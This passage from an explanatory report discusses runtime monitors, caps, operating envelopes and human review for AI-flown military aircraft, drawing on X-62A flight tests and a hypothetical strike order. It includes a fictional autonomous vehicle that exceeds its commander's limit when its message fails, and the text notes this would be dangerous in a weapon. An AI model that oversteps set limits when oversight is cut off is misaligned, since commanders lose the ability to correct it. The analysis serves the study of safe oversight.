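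These guarantees depend on the model of the aircraft's motion. A 40 km/h tailwind would carry the aircraft about 180 m further during the turn, which is more than the 100 m margin, so the designer has to allow for the strongest wind expected. False navigation signals are worse, because the monitor would enforce the boundary in the wrong place. Hobbs and colleagues describe separate failure monitors that check for missing, outdated or implausible sensor data.

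### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board.

This arrangement allowed the Air Force to fly learned software that nobody could yet verify formally. AFRL, the service's research laboratory, lists 12 flight tests with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023 the agents flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler,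 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Officials would not tell Breaking Defense how often the AI won.

The programme had made 21 test flights by that point. Even if none had needed an intervention, that would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 13 per cent of flights need one. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period, so the flights did not all test the same system. The results are therefore better evidence for the safety arrangement than for the agents. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team also tested whether agents complied with rules on weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. But the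 opponent was a known aircraft in a planned test, so the dogfights provide little evidence of how well the agents identify targets.

Newer monitors intervene more gently. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that mixes the pilot's command with a backup turn. The backup's share of the command is

e^(−β*h*),

where *h* measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the region in which the backup turn still works, and β sets how sharply the system intervenes. With β = 1, the backup's share is 5 per cent at *h* = 3, 37 per cent at *h* = 1 and 100 per cent at *h* = 0. In September 2024 Guardrails completed all 14 test points on the X-62A, even though the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The measured g-force did exceed its limit by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft responds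 to commands with a slight delay. A designer has to set the limit a little inside the one that really matters.

A human flew the aircraft in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had tested a related monitor with a learned controller, but only in simulation. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School used the X-62A to test safety rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. Kohler reports these tests in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* but gives no figures for how well the rules worked. In a parallel programme, AI agents used live infrared data to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

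### Which parts of OBJECTIVE a monitor can enforce

The same design can enforce the parts of OBJECTIVE that depend on the aircraft's own state.

| Part of the order | What the monitor uses | What happens near the limit | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the area | Estimated position, with a margin | The aircraft turns back | The aircraft stays inside if the position error is within the margin |
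| Stop after two hours | A clock | The weapons lock | No later attack |
| At most two attacks | A count of weapon releases | The weapons lock | No third attack |
| Attack only hostile radar vehicles | The classifier's report | The aircraft holds fire | No attack without a positive report, which may be false |
| Search the area | A map of the ground covered so far | The aircraft reports what it has missed | A record of the shortfall |

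The first three rows resemble ROUTE, because the monitor needs only a position, a clock and a counter. In the fourth row, the monitor can enforce CHECKED, the formula about the system's estimate, but not WANTED, because monitoring WANTED would require a classifier that nobody knows how to verify. A second classifier can still help if it makes different mistakes from the first.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) explains that some properties cannot be monitored directly because they depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour. For example, the aircraft cannot observe who owns a truck. Whether it fulfils its duty to search an area depends on its future behaviour, since an aircraft that has covered half the area may still cover the rest. By the time the monitor can be sure that the aircraft will not finish,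 it is too late to prevent the failure.

### What a smaller area and a cap achieve

A monitor can't check a target's identity, but it can enforce limits that make misidentification rarer. Suppose intelligence analysts have located all four hostile radars within a 5 by 5 km square, and the mission is limited to that square. If traffic is spread evenly, the square contains 125 of the area's 2,000 vehicles. The classifier from the original base-rate example then produces on average 3.8 correct reports and 0.01 × 121 ≈ 1.2 false ones. About 76 per cent of its reports are right, compared with 16 per cent in the full area. Two attacks on randomly chosen reports would hit about 0.5 wrong vehicles on average instead of 1.7.

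This result depends on the analysts being right.

| Hostile radars among the 125 vehicles | Correct reports | False reports | Share that are right | Radars outside the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 76% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 61% | 2 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 43% | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0% | 4 |

The smaller area cuts the number of false reports in every row because the aircraft passes fewer vehicles it could mistake for a target. It raises the share of reports that are correct only if the radars are more concentrated in the square than elsewhere. If the commander chose the square at random, it would contain a quarter of a radar on average, and the share would still be 16 per cent.

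Under this limit, the aircraft cannot attack a radar outside the square, even if it detects the radar clearly, so some targets will be missed. A radar truck driving at 50 km/h can cross the square in six minutes, so the intelligence has to be recent as well as accurate.

The aircraft can also search the smaller area faster, in under 12 minutes including turns. That leaves time in the two-hour mission for 18 second looks of six minutes each, whereas a full search of the original area left time for none. If the aircraft attacks only after two positive looks, and the second look repeats a mistake 10 per cent of the time, the chance that no wrong vehicle in the area passes both looks rises from 14 per cent to 89 per cent. Alternatively, the commander could shorten the mission to half an hour and still have time for three of these second looks.

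The cap on attacks limits the harm even if classification fails completely. If a software fault made every vehicle look like a radar, the aircraft could make at most two wrong attacks instead of 125. Loading only two missiles enforces the same cap without any software. But a single missile that hits a full bus can kill dozens of people, so the commander also has to limit the size of the weapon and where the aircraft may use it. The cap also leaves at least two of the four radars working, so the commander may need another way to protect the transport aircraft.

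### Leaving the operating envelope

Every rate in these calculations was measured or assumed for certain conditions. An operating envelope is the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work and has been shown to work. Car makers have a similar concept, the operational design domain, which can include weather, time of day and type of road. For OBJECTIVE, the envelope might require daylight, no snow, a camera distance of at most 3 km and only the kinds of vehicle that appeared in the trials.

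The aircraft can measure light and distance, but it has no instrument to detect whether the enemy has begun using a new kind of camouflage. Leahy and colleagues distinguish between a system that has left its envelope and one whose model no longer describes the envelope properly, because the two problems need different remedies. In the second case, all the measurements can look normal while the evidence behind them is out of date. They note that existing methods for spotting unfamiliar data were not designed to detect this.

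Those methods are still useful, within limits. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 vehicles are of unfamiliar kinds and the classifier labels 10 per cent of them as radars, producing four false reports. A novelty detector that flags 80 per cent of unfamiliar vehicles would leave 0.8 of these reports on average, if its misses were independent of the classifier's errors. But the detector may also miss a van that looks enough like a radar to be misclassified, so all four reports could remain.

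A monitor can also check whether the system's own output is plausible. In the 5 by 5 km square, the aircraft should produce about five reports. If the estimated rates are right, fewer than 1 flight in 500 should produce ten or more. An aircraft that searched the whole square before attacking anything could therefore hold fire if it reached ten. The count wouldn't show whether the cause was decoys, heavy traffic or a faulty camera, and a single good decoy wouldn't trigger the monitor. Lockheed Martin has tried a related idea on the X-62A. The company, quoted in The Aviationist (2026), describes new monitoring algorithms that assess how well AI agents reproduce their simulated performance in the real world. A large difference would warn testers that evidence from the simulator may not apply.

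### Choosing a fallback

A monitor can detect a problem without being able to determine how the system should respond. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect this, but it cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier in future, stop altogether or avoid hazardous conditions.

OBJECTIVE has a simple fallback for doubts about a target, which is to hold fire. Doubts about the flight are harder to handle. Suppose the aircraft is low on fuel, carries two live missiles and can no longer determine its position because of jamming. If it tries to fly home, it may stray over a town, or friendly air defences may mistake it for an enemy. If it keeps circling, it will eventually crash somewhere nobody chose. If it lands in a field, anyone could find the missiles. Someone who knows the terrain and where people live has to rank these options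 before take-off, and the ranking may differ between missions.

Two monitors can also require different actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a boundary at the same time. One solution is to deal with the most urgent danger first, which may mean crossing the boundary to avoid the ground. A combined monitor could instead look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. For OBJECTIVE, crossing the boundary would usually be less serious than hitting the ground, provided the weapons stay locked outside the boundary.

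An order to defend an area may leave no safe fallback, because holding fire can let an attack through. The Simplex design then helps much less, because it relies on a backup action known to be safe.

### Human confirmation as another monitor

A person who checks each target can use information that the automatic monitors lack. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains the usual terms, in which a human "in the loop" is directly involved in the process and a human "on the loop" oversees it. The reviewer is in the loop if the aircraft must wait for approval before each attack, and on the loop if it attacks unless the reviewer objects.

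Reviewers also make mistakes, so their contribution can be calculated in the same way as a classifier's. If a reviewer approves 95 per cent of correct reports, the share of approved attacks that are right depends on how many wrong reports the reviewer rejects.

| Area | Right before review | Reviewer rejects 80% of wrong reports | Reviewer rejects 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 km | 16% | 47% | 18% |
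| 5 by 5 km | 76% | 94% | 79% |

Wrong attacks outnumber right ones in the large area even with a careful reviewer. An inattentive reviewer helps little in either area. The smaller area also produces about 5 reports to check instead of 24, which leaves more time for each.

Time pressure is one reason a reviewer might reject too few. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued in December 2023 about air combat that "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose". A pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react, and a computer needs far less. His argument is strong for dogfights and missile defence but weak for OBJECTIVE, where the aircraft can spend six minutes on a second look.

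The other reason is over-reliance. Hepworth and colleagues warn that operators who are overconfident in a machine may fail to notice its errors. Two cases suggest that this happens in practice: the robot users came to trust a machine within minutes, and the reviewers at Minab had little reason to doubt an old label. But individual cases don't show how often a reviewer would reject a wrong target. A force could measure that by mixing known wrong targets into the reports during exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should run this test after a long run of correct reports, when people are most likely to have stopped looking carefully.

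Whether a human must approve an attack or can only object to it becomes crucial when an enemy jams the radio. An aircraft that needs approval holds fire, so the enemy can protect the radars by jamming alone. If the aircraft attacks unless someone objects, jamming removes the only human check just when something unusual is happening. If the link had a 30 per cent chance of working in each minute, independently of the others, there would be an 88 per cent chance of it working in at least one of six minutes, so an aircraft with time to spare could often wait for approval. An enemy who knew this would try to jam the link continuously. Approval, like any other information about a target, also has to expire after a set time.

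### "Meaningful human command"

Jamming is one of the main reasons Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control", the phrase many governments and campaigners use, with "meaningful human command". They take control to mean that an operator directly oversees the machine and can intervene. Under command, the commander sets the intent and the limits, and the machine acts within them without constant supervision. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that commanders write directives in advance, much as patients do for their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision requires a radio link the enemy can attack and sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy useful. They also argue that responsibility in armed forces already runs through the chain of command.

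They illustrate the idea with a fictional unmanned vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to send a notification and a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent, the vehicle's message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander later notes that the vehicle exceeded its limit and approves the detour.

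This is a sensible outcome for an ambulance, since waiting could have killed the soldier, but the same behaviour would be dangerous in a weapon. An aircraft that relaxed its boundary or its cap on attacks whenever the radio failed would do so when nobody could correct it. A specification would also have to settle an ambiguity in the story, where the order required only a notification but 5 per cent is later treated as the most the vehicle may decide alone. Partly on the basis of this story, Hepworth and colleagues conclude that machines can meet four principles of mission command that an earlier assessment had found only partly achievable. They qualify two of the four, saying that a machine can have a working model of the mission but not a human understanding of it, and can take initiative only within set bounds. The story can illustrate what they mean, but it cannot show that a real vehicle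 would interpret its orders as well as the fictional one does.

In March 2026, shortly before the paper on command appeared, Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt such control. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, more than 70 states spoke in favour of a binding standard of this kind in March. Supporters of meaningful human control still accept a role for command. The UN draft that Human Rights Watch defended in September included oversight by a "responsible chain of command" as one part of human control and judgement rather than a replacement for it.

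Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that people often consider the phrase "meaningful human control" vague and impractical. A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blames much of the deadlock at the UN on states' insistence on using the phrase to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Official wording also varies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Britain's JSP 936 requires "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

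For OBJECTIVE, the choice matters most when the link fails after the classifier has reported a radar. Under command, the aircraft may attack on that report alone, as long as it stays within its limits. Under a strict reading of control, it must hold fire until someone can intervene again.
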